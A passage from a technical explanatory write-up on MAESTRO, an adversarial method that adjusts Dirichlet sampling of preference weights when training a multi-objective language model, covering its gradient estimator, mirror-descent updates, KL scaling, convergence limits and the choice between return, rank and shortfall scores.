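| Ideal conditioned policy | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The conditioned policy's return is lowest at intermediate preference weights, where the objectives conflict most. In their harmlessness and helpfulness experiment on BeaverTails, Lee and colleagues found far higher returns at the two vertices than near the centre. An adversary in this setting therefore tends to select intermediate weights. The low return there may only reflect what is attainable, so the shortfall, V\*(w) − J_w, is worth considering as well as the return.

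MAESTRO's objective takes the minimum over sampling distributions instead of single preferences:

maximize over policies [ minimum over p in 𝒫 of E[J_w], with w drawn from p ]

The ambiguity set 𝒫 contains every sampling distribution that the adversary may use. If it contains only one distribution, the formula reduces to fixed sampling. Adding distributions to 𝒫 can lower the minimum for a given policy but never raise it, because the adversary has more options to choose from.

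### Why the adversary uses a Dirichlet distribution

With no restriction on 𝒫, the adversary would always put all the probability on the single worst preference, because the expected return is an average of the returns at the sampled preferences and cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

This makes training unstable. Suppose the policy's return is 0.50 at preference (0.2, 0.8), 0.51 at (0.7, 0.3), and higher everywhere else. The adversary would train the policy only at (0.2, 0.8) until the return there passed 0.51, then switch to (0.7, 0.3). Improvements at any other preference would not raise the worst-case return.

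MAESTRO avoids this by restricting 𝒫 to Dirichlet distributions whose parameters all lie between α_min = 0.001 and α_max = 100. With two objectives, the most concentrated distribution available is α = (100, 100), which gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.035. About 95% of draws then have w₁ between 0.43 and 0.57, so the policy still trains on a range of nearby preferences.

The restriction has a price, because the adversary can no longer isolate the worst preference. Lee and colleagues bound the difference between the lowest average return in the Dirichlet family and the return at the worst single preference. For M objectives it is at most

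L · (√(M/(α_max + 1)) + 2Mα_min/α_max)

Here L is a constant such that if the absolute changes in the weights add up to d, the return changes by at most L · d. The bound also requires α_max to be at least M · α_min.

The first term covers the scatter of draws around their mean. The second is needed because the mean cannot reach the edge of the simplex when α_min is positive. With two objectives and MAESTRO's limits, the first term is √(2/101), or about 0.14, and the second is only 0.00004. The bound is therefore about 0.14L, and halving it would require α_max to be about four times as large.

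For the ideal conditioned policy in the table, L is 1.5, so the bound is 0.21. The actual gap is about 0.08, since the lowest Dirichlet average is 1.58 and the value at the worst point is 1.5. L is harder to determine for a language model, and it can be large if a small change in the preference weights turns a full answer into a refusal.

Using a Dirichlet distribution instead of a single point leaves two problems unsolved. Lee and colleagues note that the objective can still change abruptly when a different Dirichlet distribution becomes the worst one. A Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all exceed 1 also has a single peak, so it cannot concentrate on two separate hard regions at once.

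### What the optimality result guarantees

Lee and colleagues support the objective with a proposition about a model that serves every preference almost perfectly. It assumes that some single conditioned policy π\* satisfies

J_w(π\*) ≥ V\*(w) − ε for every w

Therefore, π\* comes within ε of the best possible value of the max-min objective for any nonempty ambiguity set. At each preference w, any other policy returns at most V\*(w), which exceeds π\*'s return by no more than ε, so no policy beats π\* by more than ε. The same bound holds after averaging over any distribution of preferences and then taking the minimum over distributions.

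At ε = 0, π\* is also Pareto-optimal at every preference that gives all objectives some weight. Elsewhere it is weakly Pareto-optimal.

The assumption is demanding because the error ε includes both what the policy loses by sharing one network across preferences and the return it gives up to the KL penalty. Lee and colleagues suggest comparing the conditioned model with separate models trained for individual preferences. The largest gap gives a lower limit on ε, so a small gap is encouraging but cannot confirm the assumption. They note that MAESTRO's fronts match those of the separate MORLHF models.

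The proposition also gives no reason to prefer an adversary. It holds equally for an ambiguity set that contains a single fixed distribution.

Lee and colleagues state that the converse is false, because a policy can be optimal for the max-min objective without being Pareto-optimal at every preference. For example, if the adversary may choose any distribution, the coin toss in the table scores 1.5, the same as the ideal conditioned policy, although it ignores the user's request and achieves half of what is attainable at the vertices.

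The two policies score only slightly differently under the Dirichlet restriction, at 1.58 and 1.5. The gap is much larger under uniform sampling, where they average 2.25 and 1.5. The worst-case objective alone therefore provides little incentive to follow the weights where returns are already high.

MAESTRO's trained model does follow them, as its different answers to the hunting question show. One likely reason is that the adversary starts from the uniform distribution and changes it gradually, so the policy is trained on the whole simplex early on.

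### Deciding which preferences to serve

Before choosing an ambiguity set, a developer has to decide which preferences the model should serve. The full simplex includes w = (0, 1), which gives harmlessness no weight. Lee and colleagues include this preference in their evaluation, and the limits on α hardly restrict it during training, since α = (0.001, 100) gives harmlessness an average weight of 0.00001.

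Under a fixed distribution, the developer can limit how often the model is asked to consider only helpfulness. An adversary may make such requests common if they produce low returns, which would give the model extra practice at disregarding harm. Requests to consider only harmlessness would likewise give it practice at disregarding helpfulness.

One remedy is to restrict the weights to part of the simplex, as Kubo and colleagues do for other reasons. To keep at least 20% of the weight on harmlessness, a developer can draw w from the Dirichlet distribution and replace it with (0.2 + 0.8w₁, 0.8w₂) in both the prompt and the reward. The adversary then works as before, but the lowest weight it can put on harmlessness is 0.2, when it selects (0.2, 0.8).

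A minimum weight on harmlessness does not guarantee a harmless response. With the invented scores for the hunting question, the list of animals beats the refusal whenever harmlessness has less than about 57% of the weight, so with a 20% minimum the list would still win at the most helpful setting. If some responses are unacceptable to every user, the developer needs a separate rule to exclude them.

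## Running the adversary step by step

MAESTRO alternates between two updates. The adversary changes the Dirichlet parameters α, and the policy then trains on preferences from the new distribution. At the start every parameter is 1, so sampling is uniform. Each iteration runs in this order:

1. Take 8 prompts and draw a weight vector for each from Dir(α).
2. Generate a response to each prompt, with the weights in the prefix, and score it with every reward model.
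3. Turn each response's rewards into one payoff, R, by weighting how highly each reward ranks within the batch.
4. Estimate how the average payoff would change with each parameter of α, and move α so as to lower it.
5. Take 64 new prompts and draw a weight vector for each from the updated distribution.
6. Generate and score responses to these prompts, and update the policy with PPO.

The first 8 responses serve only the adversary, and the policy never trains on them.

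In the last step, PPO needs a prediction of the reward to compute advantages. MAESTRO adds one small output layer per objective, called a value head, to the shared network. Head m predicts the final reward on objective m, and PPO uses that prediction to compute an advantage A_m. The policy update then uses the weighted sum w₁A₁ + … + w_M A_M. The advantage formula is linear, so this sum equals the advantage that PPO would compute from the weighted reward and the weighted predictions. Separate heads only have to learn how the policy's responses change with the prefix, while a single head would also have to learn how the weights combine the rewards.

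Lee and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned for 20,000 steps before PPO |
| Trainable part | low-rank adapters (small matrices added to a frozen network), rank 64 |
| Response length | 128 tokens |
| Policy learning rate | 0.00001 |
| PPO | 4 passes over each batch, clipping distance 0.2 |
| KL penalty | coefficient 0.2, target divergence 3 |
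| Adversary's step size, η | 0.1 for two objectives, 0.3 for three |
| Limits on each parameter of α | 0.001 and 100 |
| Training length | one pass through the prompts |

### Estimating the gradient

To lower the average return, the adversary needs its derivative with respect to each α_i. The return J_w has no formula, because it depends on generated text and on reward models. The sampling density p_α(w) does have one, and its derivative is enough:

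∇E[J_w] = ∫ J_w ∇p_α(w) dw = ∫ J_w p_α(w) ∇log p_α(w) dw = E[J_w · ∇log p_α(w)]

The middle step uses the rule that the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p. The last expression is an average over draws from the current distribution, so the adversary can estimate it from a sample. Statisticians call ∇log p the score, and *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists three names for the resulting method: the score-function estimator, the likelihood-ratio method and REINFORCE.

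For a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters sum to S, the log density is

log Γ(S) − Σ log Γ(α_i) + Σ (α_i − 1) log w_i

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Differentiating with respect to α_i gives the score

s_i = log w_i − ψ(α_i) + ψ(S)

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of log Γ. ψ(1) is about −0.577, and because ψ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1/x, ψ(2) is about 0.423. The average of log w_i under the Dirichlet distribution is ψ(α_i) − ψ(S), so the score is log w_i minus its average. With α = (1, 1), that average is −1, and the score is positive when w_i is greater than about 0.37.

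The estimate from a batch of B draws is

ĝ_i = (1/B) Σ (R_j − b) · s_ij

where R_j is the payoff of draw j, s_ij is its score for α_i, and b is a baseline. Because the score averages zero, subtracting a constant from every payoff doesn't change the expected value of the estimate, but it can greatly reduce the noise. MAESTRO uses the batch's mean payoff as the baseline. Each payoff is part of the mean that MAESTRO subtracts from it, which shrinks the estimate by a factor of 1 − 1/B on average if the payoffs are independent. With 8 draws the factor is 7/8, and a slightly larger step size would cancel it.

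### Turning the gradient into a new distribution

Mirror descent chooses new parameters by balancing two aims: a low value of the linear approximation to the average payoff, and a short distance from the old parameters. It minimizes

η · Σ ĝ_i α_i + D(α, α_old)

The step size η sets how much the gradient counts. MAESTRO builds the distance D from the unnormalized entropy, Φ(α) = Σ α_i (log α_i − 1), which gives

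D(α, α_old) = Σ [α_i log(α_i/α_old,i) − α_i + α_old,i]

Setting the derivative with respect to α_i to zero yields η ĝ_i + log(α_i/α_old,i) = 0, and therefore

α_i = α_old,i · exp(−η ĝ_i)

A positive ĝ_i means that raising α_i would raise the average payoff, so the adversary lowers α_i.

Replacing the distance D with half the squared difference in the same minimization gives the ordinary additive step, α_old,i − η ĝ_i. *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors* (Kivinen and Warmuth, 1997) compares the additive step with a multiplicative one.

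The multiplicative step keeps the Dirichlet parameters positive, which they must be. If α_i is 0.02, ĝ_i is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the multiplicative step gives 0.019, while the additive step gives −0.03. An additive method could reset negative values to the lower limit of 0.001, but a modest gradient would then cut α_i by a factor of twenty.

The distance D also reflects how much a change matters. Moving a parameter from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles it and can alter the sampling substantially, while moving it from 10 to 10.01 has almost no effect. Under D, the first move is more than 700 times as large as the second, whereas under the additive method they are the same size.

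Third, MAESTRO leaves the parameters α unnormalized, so the adversary can change both the mean weights and how tightly the draws cluster around them. Many multiplicative methods update a probability vector and then rescale it to sum to 1, as Ramesh and colleagues do with group weights. Rescaling α this way would fix its total, and the adversary could then change only the mean weights.

### One step worked by hand

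Suppose that α = (1, 1) and η = 0.1, and that the adversary draws four weight vectors instead of eight. The payoffs below are invented, but they are lower for balanced weights than for extreme ones, as in Lee and colleagues' harmlessness and helpfulness experiment. The baseline is the mean payoff, 0.575. With α = (1, 1), the score for α₁ is log w₁ + 1.

| w₁ | Payoff | Payoff minus baseline | Score for α₁ | Product |
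|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | +0.125 | −1.30 | −0.163 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | −0.125 | +0.08 | −0.010 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.125 | +0.49 | −0.061 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | +0.125 | +0.89 | +0.112 |

The products average about −0.031, which is ĝ₁. The payoffs are symmetric, so ĝ₂ has the same value. Each parameter becomes

1 × exp(0.1 × 0.031) ≈ 1.003

The mean weights stay at (0.5, 0.5) and the total of α rises from 2 to about 2.006, so future draws cluster slightly closer to the centre, where the payoffs are low. If MAESTRO rescaled α to keep its total at 2, this step would have no effect.

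The four scores in this small batch happen to average 0.04 instead of zero, which would have cut the estimate to −0.007 without the baseline.

Different payoffs would move the mean instead. If the payoffs were 0.45 at w₁ = 0.1 and 0.4, and 0.70 at 0.6 and 0.9, the estimates would be about +0.081 and −0.081. The parameters would become 0.992 and 1.008. Their total would barely change, but the mean weight on the first objective would fall from 0.500 to 0.496.

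### How the steps add up

A BeaverTails run lasts about 470 iterations. If every step multiplied α by the same factor as the first, both parameters would end at about 4.2. But the gradient weakens as the draws cluster, because fewer extreme draws are left to remove.

A smooth payoff curve makes this easy to calculate. The curve 0.433 + 1.667(w₁ − 0.5)² passes through all four points in the table. When both parameters equal a, its average is 0.433 + 0.417/(2a + 1), and the gradient for each parameter is

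−0.417/(2a + 1)²

This is −0.046 at a = 1 and −0.012 at a = 2.5. With batches of 8, and with the whole run treated as a smooth path, the value of a after T iterations satisfies

2a² + 4a + log a = 6 + 0.365 · ηT

At η = 0.1 and T = 470, a is about 2.5, and 3% of draws put more than 0.9 of the weight on one objective, down from 20% at the start. In a batch of 64 prompts, that is a drop from about 13 to about 2.

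Individual steps are much less reliable than the total. At the start, chance variation in the 8 draws alone gives each estimate a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is larger than the gradient. Many early steps would therefore go the wrong way. Over 470 iterations, these errors partly cancel, and their net effect is typically to shift log a by about 0.15 or less, compared with a systematic rise of 0.9. Random differences between responses would add more noise.

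The calculation also shows what η controls. These are the results after 470 iterations on the same payoff curve:

| η | Both parameters of α | Draws with one weight above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed uniform sampling) | 1 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 8.4 | under 0.01% |

With a very small η, the adversary barely differs from fixed uniform sampling, while a large η almost stops training on extreme preferences. The developer no longer has to choose α in advance but must choose η instead, which has a similar effect. The number of iterations, T, matters as much as η because the formula depends only on their product, ηT. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training examples, so one pass would take roughly 2,500 iterations, and at η = 0.1 both parameters would reach about 6. A developer who moves to a larger dataset should therefore reconsider η.

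In a real run, the payoff curve changes too. More training on balanced preferences should improve the policy's responses to them, which would weaken or reverse the adversary's gradient. Lee and colleagues tested several learning rates for the policy but don't report doing the same for η, and they don't explain why they tripled it for three objectives.

### Why the parameters have limits

After each update, MAESTRO clips every parameter to the range 0.001 to 100. In the worked example, the parameters would need more than half a million iterations to reach the upper limit, so the step size and the length of training restrict the adversary long before that limit does.

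The parameters are more likely to reach the lower limit. If the payoffs in the example were reversed, with low values at the extremes, the average gradient would lower both parameters from 1 to 0.001 in about 350 iterations. Small parameters produce draws very close to the vertices, where one of the weights is tiny and its logarithm is a large negative number.

This makes the gradient estimate extremely noisy. Lee and colleagues show that the variance of the score is ψ′(α_i) − ψ′(S), where ψ′ is the derivative of the digamma function, and that ψ′(α_i) grows like 1/α_i² near zero. The table shows the effect for two equal parameters. The last column assumes η = 0.1, batches of 8, and payoff noise unrelated to the weights with a standard deviation of 0.125.

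| Both parameters | Standard deviation of the score | Typical random change in a parameter per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 87 | a factor of 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 866 | a factor of 46 |

The lower limit of 0.001 keeps the variance finite, as the theory requires, but the estimate is still too noisy to be useful at that limit. A single noisy batch could multiply a parameter by 46. Weights can also be as small as e^(−1000), which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. A developer who expects the adversary to favour extreme preferences could raise the lower limit to 0.1. The noise is manageable there, and about 81% of draws still put more than 0.9 of the weight on one objective.

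Another remedy is to run ordinary gradient descent on log α. By the chain rule, this multiplies ĝ_i by α_i, so the noise no longer grows without bound as α_i approaches zero. But a parameter that has become very small would take a long time to grow back.

### Adjusting the KL penalty

A conditioned policy may need a weaker KL penalty than a model trained on one objective. On each prompt, each of its objectives gets only part of the weight that a single objective would get, while the penalty keeps its full strength β.

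Lee and colleagues work out the correction for a policy that ignores its prefix. Such a policy trains in effect on the average weight vector μ, and its best probability for a response is proportional to

π_ref · exp((μ₁r₁ + … + μ_M r_M)/β)

The optimal policy for an expert trained only on objective m is proportional to π_ref · exp(r_m/β_expert). The reward r_m has the same influence in both formulas when β = β_expert · μ_m. If the sampling distribution weights all M objectives equally, each μ_m is 1/M, so β should be β_expert/M. With β_expert = 0.2, β is 0.1 for two objectives and 0.067 for three.

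The argument is exact only for a policy that ignores the preference, which is the failure that training is meant to prevent. For a policy that follows its prefix, no single coefficient works. Under symmetric sampling, matching a separate model trained at (0.8, 0.2) requires a coefficient of 0.125 for the first objective and 0.5 for the second. The adversary can also make the sampling asymmetric. With α = (2, 3), the average weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and the formula for a policy that ignores its prefix gives coefficients of 0.08 for one objective and 0.12 for the other.

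Lee and colleagues found that the scaled coefficients improved MAESTRO's fronts, which they take as a sign that the policy had not fully learned to follow its prefix. However, the scaled runs also multiplied the target KL divergence by M, and the software adjusts the KL coefficient during training to keep the divergence near that target. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the extra freedom to move away from the reference model. A run that raises only the target would help separate the two effects.

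### Why the adversary has no convergence guarantee

The expected return is linear in the sampling distribution. If a developer samples from p half the time and from q the other half, the expected return is the average of the returns under p and q. An adversary that could choose any distribution would therefore have a convex problem, in which every local minimum is global. *Mirror Descent-Ascent for mean-field min-max problems* (2024) analyses mirror descent on whole probability distributions, for games that are convex for one player and concave for the other.

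MAESTRO loses this convexity because it updates Dirichlet parameters instead. This happens even when the return is simply w₁, whose average is α₁/(α₁ + α₂). With α₂ = 1, the average is 0.50 at α₁ = 1 and 0.75 at α₁ = 3. If the function were convex, its value at α₁ = 2 would be at most the midpoint, 0.625, but it is 0.667. The adversary may therefore settle on a moderately hard region near its starting point and miss a harder one elsewhere.

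A grid of preferences would keep the problem convex. With two objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, the adversary could keep a separate probability for each of the 11 preferences and update them all multiplicatively, so it could give high probability to two separate hard regions at once. But it would need an estimate of the return at every grid point, and 8 responses per iteration cannot cover 11 points, let alone the 66 for three objectives. The Dirichlet distribution needs only one parameter per objective, and each draw provides information about all of them.

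The gradient estimate is also an approximation. A response's payoff depends on how it compares with the rest of the batch, and the weights for the other responses came from the same Dirichlet distribution. Changing α would therefore also change the standard of comparison, but the estimate leaves out this effect. Lee and colleagues call the update a "stochastic semi-gradient heuristic" motivated by the minimax objective. They judge it by experiment and do not claim that it converges to a solution of that objective.

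### What convex theory offers

Convergence proofs for similar algorithms, including the one by Ramesh and colleagues, assume convex losses, so they don't cover a neural network trained as a whole. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) gives the same 1/√T rate for an earlier algorithm of this kind. Both proofs apply to the average of the model's parameters over all T steps.

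This average can behave very differently from the final model, because two competing players may cycle around a solution without converging to it. Suppose a policy improves at balanced preferences by getting worse at extreme ones. The adversary then moves toward the extremes, the policy improves there at the expense of balanced preferences, and the cycle begins again. The average over the cycle may be a good compromise even if the model is never close to it at any step.

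Simple games show the same behaviour. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) covers Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. At equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probability, but players who use multiplicative updates spend most of their time near fixed choices. According to *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (2022), related algorithms such as optimistic mirror descent do converge at the final step. MAESTRO neither averages its models nor uses one of these algorithms, so even a convex policy problem would not guarantee that its last model is good.

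### Reducing oscillation

Oscillation is worse when the adversary always jumps to the single worst case. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Online Mirror Descent for Tchebycheff Scalarization in Multi-Objective Learning*, address this problem for models that serve one trade-off at a time. Tchebycheff scalarization replaces the weighted sum of losses with the largest weighted loss:

minimize over θ [ max over i of w_i f_i(θ) ]

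Here f_i is the loss on objective i, θ is the model's parameters, and the user's weights w stay fixed. Minimizing this formula can find points in the non-convex parts of the Pareto front that a weighted sum misses. But training on it directly works on only one objective at each step, so it can swing between objectives just as an unrestricted adversary would swing between preferences.

Liu and colleagues give each objective an additional weight λ_i, multiply it by exp(η w_i f_i) at every step, and rescale the λ_i to sum to 1. Objectives with large accumulated losses gradually gain influence, while the others still receive some training. MAESTRO's small steps in α provide similar smoothing, but its adversary chooses which preferences to train on, whereas Liu and colleagues' adversary chooses which objective to improve for a fixed preference.

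For convex losses, they prove a bound on the expected error. The part that depends on the number of objectives, m, shrinks in proportion to √(log m/T), where T is the number of steps. The constants are large enough to matter in short runs. With two objectives, losses between 0 and 1, and 470 steps, the adversary's part of the bound is about 0.17, and the model's part adds to that.

The proof first used the plain average of all the models from training, but the early models are poor and make the average worse. Liu and colleagues therefore discard any model if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. They give each discarded model's share of the average to the models that beat it. The convergence guarantee stays the same.

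The method was tested on image classification with ten groups of differently rotated images, using a neural network, which the convex proof does not cover. Direct Tchebycheff training oscillated and improved slowly, while the gradual updates made training steadier. With multiplicative updates, the plain average of the models reached a mean accuracy of 59.3%, and the selective average reached 65.9%. The loss on the worst group fell from 1.25 to 1.16, although accuracy became slightly less even across the groups.

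The selective average was not better in every comparison. In a test with two groups and three different preferences, it gave more accurate models than the plain average but a narrower range of trade-offs, which is a concern for a conditioned policy because it has to cover the whole range. A developer using MAESTRO could still save models at intervals and compare both kinds of average with the final model across the preference grid, since averaging low-rank adapters takes almost no compute compared with training.

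## Choosing the score that defines "served worst"

The adversary moves toward preferences with low payoffs, so the definition of the payoff determines which trade-offs the model practises. There are four main candidates:

| Score | The adversary moves toward preferences where | Extra information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw return, J_w | the weighted reward is lowest | none |
| Within-batch rank | responses rank lowest on the objectives that w emphasizes | none |
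| Shortfall, V\*(w) − J_w | the model is furthest below the best attainable return | an estimate of V\*(w) |
| Expected improvement | more training would raise the return most | a forecast of the gain |

Return and rank measure how well the model does now, while shortfall and expected improvement measure how much better it could do. MAESTRO uses rank.

### How raw return depends on the reward models

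Raw return depends on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary. Suppose a model's return is 0.9 at (1, 0), 0.6 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0.8 at (0, 1), where the first weight is for harmlessness. An adversary that picks the preference with the lowest return would choose (0.5, 0.5). If the developer adds 1 to every harmlessness reward, the returns become 1.9, 1.1 and 0.8, and the adversary would choose (0, 1) instead. This switch is misleading because, for any given preference, the change raises the weighted reward of every response by the same amount and so doesn't affect which responses score best.

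The scale of the rewards also affects the adversary. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the adversary's gradient estimate by 10, which has the same effect as raising its step size η from 0.1 to 1. In the earlier calculation, that increase almost eliminated training on extreme preferences. If only one reward has a large scale, differences in that reward mostly determine which way the adversary moves.

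Subtracting V\*(w) would solve the first problem but not the second. A constant added to one reward raises V\*(w) and J_w equally, but the shortfall still grows in proportion to the rewards.

### MAESTRO's smoothed rank

MAESTRO replaces each reward with an approximate rank among the 8 responses in the adversary's batch. For response j and objective m, the smoothed rank is

r̃_jm = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ σ(τ(r_jm − r_km))

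where the sum runs over the other responses k, B is the batch size, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Each term is near 1 if response j has a much higher reward than response k, near 0 if it has a much lower one, and 0.5 if they tie. The payoff is the weighted sum of the ranks, with the weights from response j's own prefix:

R_j = w₁r̃_j1 + … + w_M r̃_jM

The parameter τ sets how sharply the formula separates responses. At MAESTRO's setting of τ = 1, three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and −1 have smoothed ranks of 0.842, 0.575 and 0.083. Adding 100 to all three rewards leaves the ranks unchanged, because the formula uses only the differences between rewards. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the ranks almost 1, 0.5 and 0, so a reward with a large scale has a limited effect on the payoff. As τ grows, the formula approaches the ordinary rank, which stays the same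 under any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards.

The ranks on each objective always average 0.5 within a batch, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. The formula therefore removes the overall level of each objective. Lee and colleagues show what remains when the rewards in a batch are close together. Their approximation is equivalent to

R_j ≈ 1/2 + (τ/4) · Σ w_m(r_jm − average of r_km over the other responses)

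The payoff thus compares response j with responses the model wrote for other prompts and preferences, all scored with response j's weights. It is low where the model's adaptation to the prefix helps little.

Scoring by rank can move the adversary in a different direction from scoring by raw return. Suppose a policy ignores its prefix and earns average rewards of (0.9, 0.3). With raw return, the adversary would move toward (0, 1). But the policy's expected rank is 0.5 on both objectives whatever the prefix, so its expected payoff is 0.5 at every preference, and the adversary would move only at random.

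The ranks stop a reward with a large numerical scale from dominating the adversary's choices, but the policy still trains on the raw weighted reward, so that reward can dominate the policy's updates.

The exact form of the payoff seems to matter little. Lee and colleagues replaced the ranks with min–max normalization, which rescales each reward from its known range to between 0 and 1. On both BeaverTails pairs, the fronts averaged over five seeds were close to the original ones. They conclude that the rank formula does not explain MAESTRO's results, and that its only benefit is that the developer does not need to know each reward's range. Varying τ from 0.5 to 5 also made little difference. For harmlessness and helpfulness, moderate values spaced the outcomes somewhat more evenly than τ = 5 did, while the other two pairs showed no consistent pattern.

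### When a low return is the best attainable

Rescaling cannot show whether a low return reflects poor training or a hard trade-off. A worked illustration with invented numbers separates the two. Let the best outcomes on two objectives form a quarter circle of radius 1, running from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The attainable value is then

V\*(w) = √(w₁² + w₂²)

which is 1 at the vertices and 0.707 at the centre. A fully steerable policy reaches V\*(w) everywhere. A constant policy ignores w and always returns the outcome (0.707, 0.707).

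| Preference | Attainable value | Return of the constant policy | Its shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.825 | 0.707 | 0.118 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.825 | 0.707 | 0.118 |
| (0, 1) | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.293 |

Like the coin toss in the three-action example, the constant policy matches the steerable policy's worst-case return, because no policy can return more than 0.707 at the centre. The largest shortfall differs between them, at 0.293 for the constant policy and zero for the steerable one.

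Under the Dirichlet restriction with MAESTRO's limit of α_max = 100, the steerable policy again averages only slightly higher, 0.709 to 0.707. With a limit of 5, it would average 0.738. A tighter limit on concentration therefore rewards the policy more for following its prefix, but moves the objective further from the true worst case.

The example also shows that using return as the score can waste training. The steerable policy has nothing left to learn, yet its return is still lowest at the centre, so the adversary keeps sampling balanced preferences more often. The smoothed rank has the same weakness. If sampling is uniform, the steerable policy's expected payoff is about 0.52 at the centre and 0.59 at the vertices, so the adversary again shifts towards balanced preferences. With shortfall as the score, the sampling distribution would not change.

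The constant policy is less of a danger in a real run, because its return does not systematically push the adversary away from the uniform distribution. Under that distribution, the model could raise its average return from 0.707 to 0.812 by learning to follow the prefix. The greater risk is that the adversary concentrates on the centre before the model has learned to serve the edges.

### Regret as an alternative to risk

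Machine-learning theorists have studied the same choice for models that must work on several data distributions. They call a model's expected loss on a distribution its risk. Its regret, or excess risk, is the difference between that risk and the lowest attainable on the same distribution. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that a model with the lowest worst-case risk can have a large regret.

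In their example, a model must estimate the mean of two distributions under squared loss. The first always produces 0.1, and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Estimate | Risk on the first | Risk on the second | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

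Minimizing the worst risk selects 0.6, which is a poor estimate for the first distribution and barely better for the second. The second distribution's randomness dominates the comparison because it adds an unavoidable 0.25 to the risk of any estimate. Minimizing the worst regret, which excludes this unavoidable loss, selects 0.3. A balanced preference on the quarter circle resembles the noisy distribution because its return is low however well the policy is trained.

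Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which worst-case risk arguably makes the better choice. It has two distributions and three models, and the third model's risk on the first distribution is slightly above 0.5. With that risk set to 0.51, the figures are:

| Model | Risk on the first | Risk on the second | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
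| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects Model 2, which is 0.01 better on the first distribution but 0.5 worse on the second. This happens because of Model 1, which is perfect on the first distribution and fails on the second. No model suitable for both distributions can come close to Model 1's score on the first, so both other models have a large regret there, and the trivial difference between them decides the outcome. According to Agarwal and Zhang, this can happen when the best model differs greatly between distributions, possibly because of overfitting.

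The same problem could arise with preferences. A model trained only for harmlessness might earn a very high reward by refusing everything. The shortfall at (1, 0) would then stay large for any conditioned model that shares its parameters across preferences, so the adversary would keep sampling (1, 0) even if more training there helped little.

Some theoretical work on multiple preferences targets shortfall. In *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, Wang (2026) asks how many simulator queries a learner needs to keep the shortfall below a tolerance at every preference and every starting state. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the required number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of objectives, and stops growing once that logarithm reaches the number of states. Wang's procedure queries every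 state-action pair equally often, without an adversary. It then computes a separate policy for each preference a user requests, so no single network has to divide its training among preferences.

### The case for return

Shortfall compares each user with the best that they could have had. An egalitarian might object that what matters is how much users actually receive. Suppose two policies on the quarter circle give these returns to a user at the centre and a user at a vertex:

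| Policy | Return at the centre | Return at the vertex | Lowest return | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Judged by shortfall, B is better. But the user who already has less gets 0.10 less under B than under A, so that the vertex user can come closer to a higher maximum. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would choose A, and would not think the vertex user deserves more merely because more is possible for them. MaxMin-RLHF gives the same kind of priority to the group of annotators with the lowest score.

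This argument works only if returns are comparable between users. At (1, 0) the return is a harmlessness score, and at (0, 1) it is a helpfulness score. A return of 0.7 represents the same benefit to both users only if the two reward models share a meaningful zero and scale, which training on pairwise choices does not provide. MAESTRO's ranks make the rewards easier to combine but discard the absolute levels that the egalitarian argument depends on. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off users therefore needs calibrated rewards, for example from people rating how useful they found responses to their own requests.

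Even then, an egalitarian has little reason to train the model on a preference whose return cannot rise. If the return at the centre is already at its maximum, more training there helps nobody. The two scores imply different answers about who should benefit only when a change to the model would help one user and harm another.

### Estimating the shortfall

The adversary would need only a simple change, subtracting V\*(w_j) from the payoff of each draw before estimating the gradient. The payoff would have to use raw or min–max normalized rewards, because a smoothed rank depends on the rest of the batch and has no fixed maximum.

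Finding V\*(w) takes much more computation. The direct method trains a reference model at each preference and records its return. Lee and colleagues' eleven MORLHF models provide such references but took more than eleven times as long to train as MAESTRO. A developer who has such models could also use them to serve users directly.

Reference models also tend to underestimate V\*(w), because training may stop before reaching the best policy and the KL penalty lowers the reward they achieve. If one reference model trains badly, the shortfall for its preference appears small, and the adversary samples that preference too rarely.

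*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives two ways to obtain the references for m distributions. The staged method trains one model per distribution, estimates each model's risk on new data, and then trains the shared model against those fixed estimates. With T samples per distribution at each stage, it uses 3mT samples. The developer must choose T in advance and has no usable shared model until the last stage.

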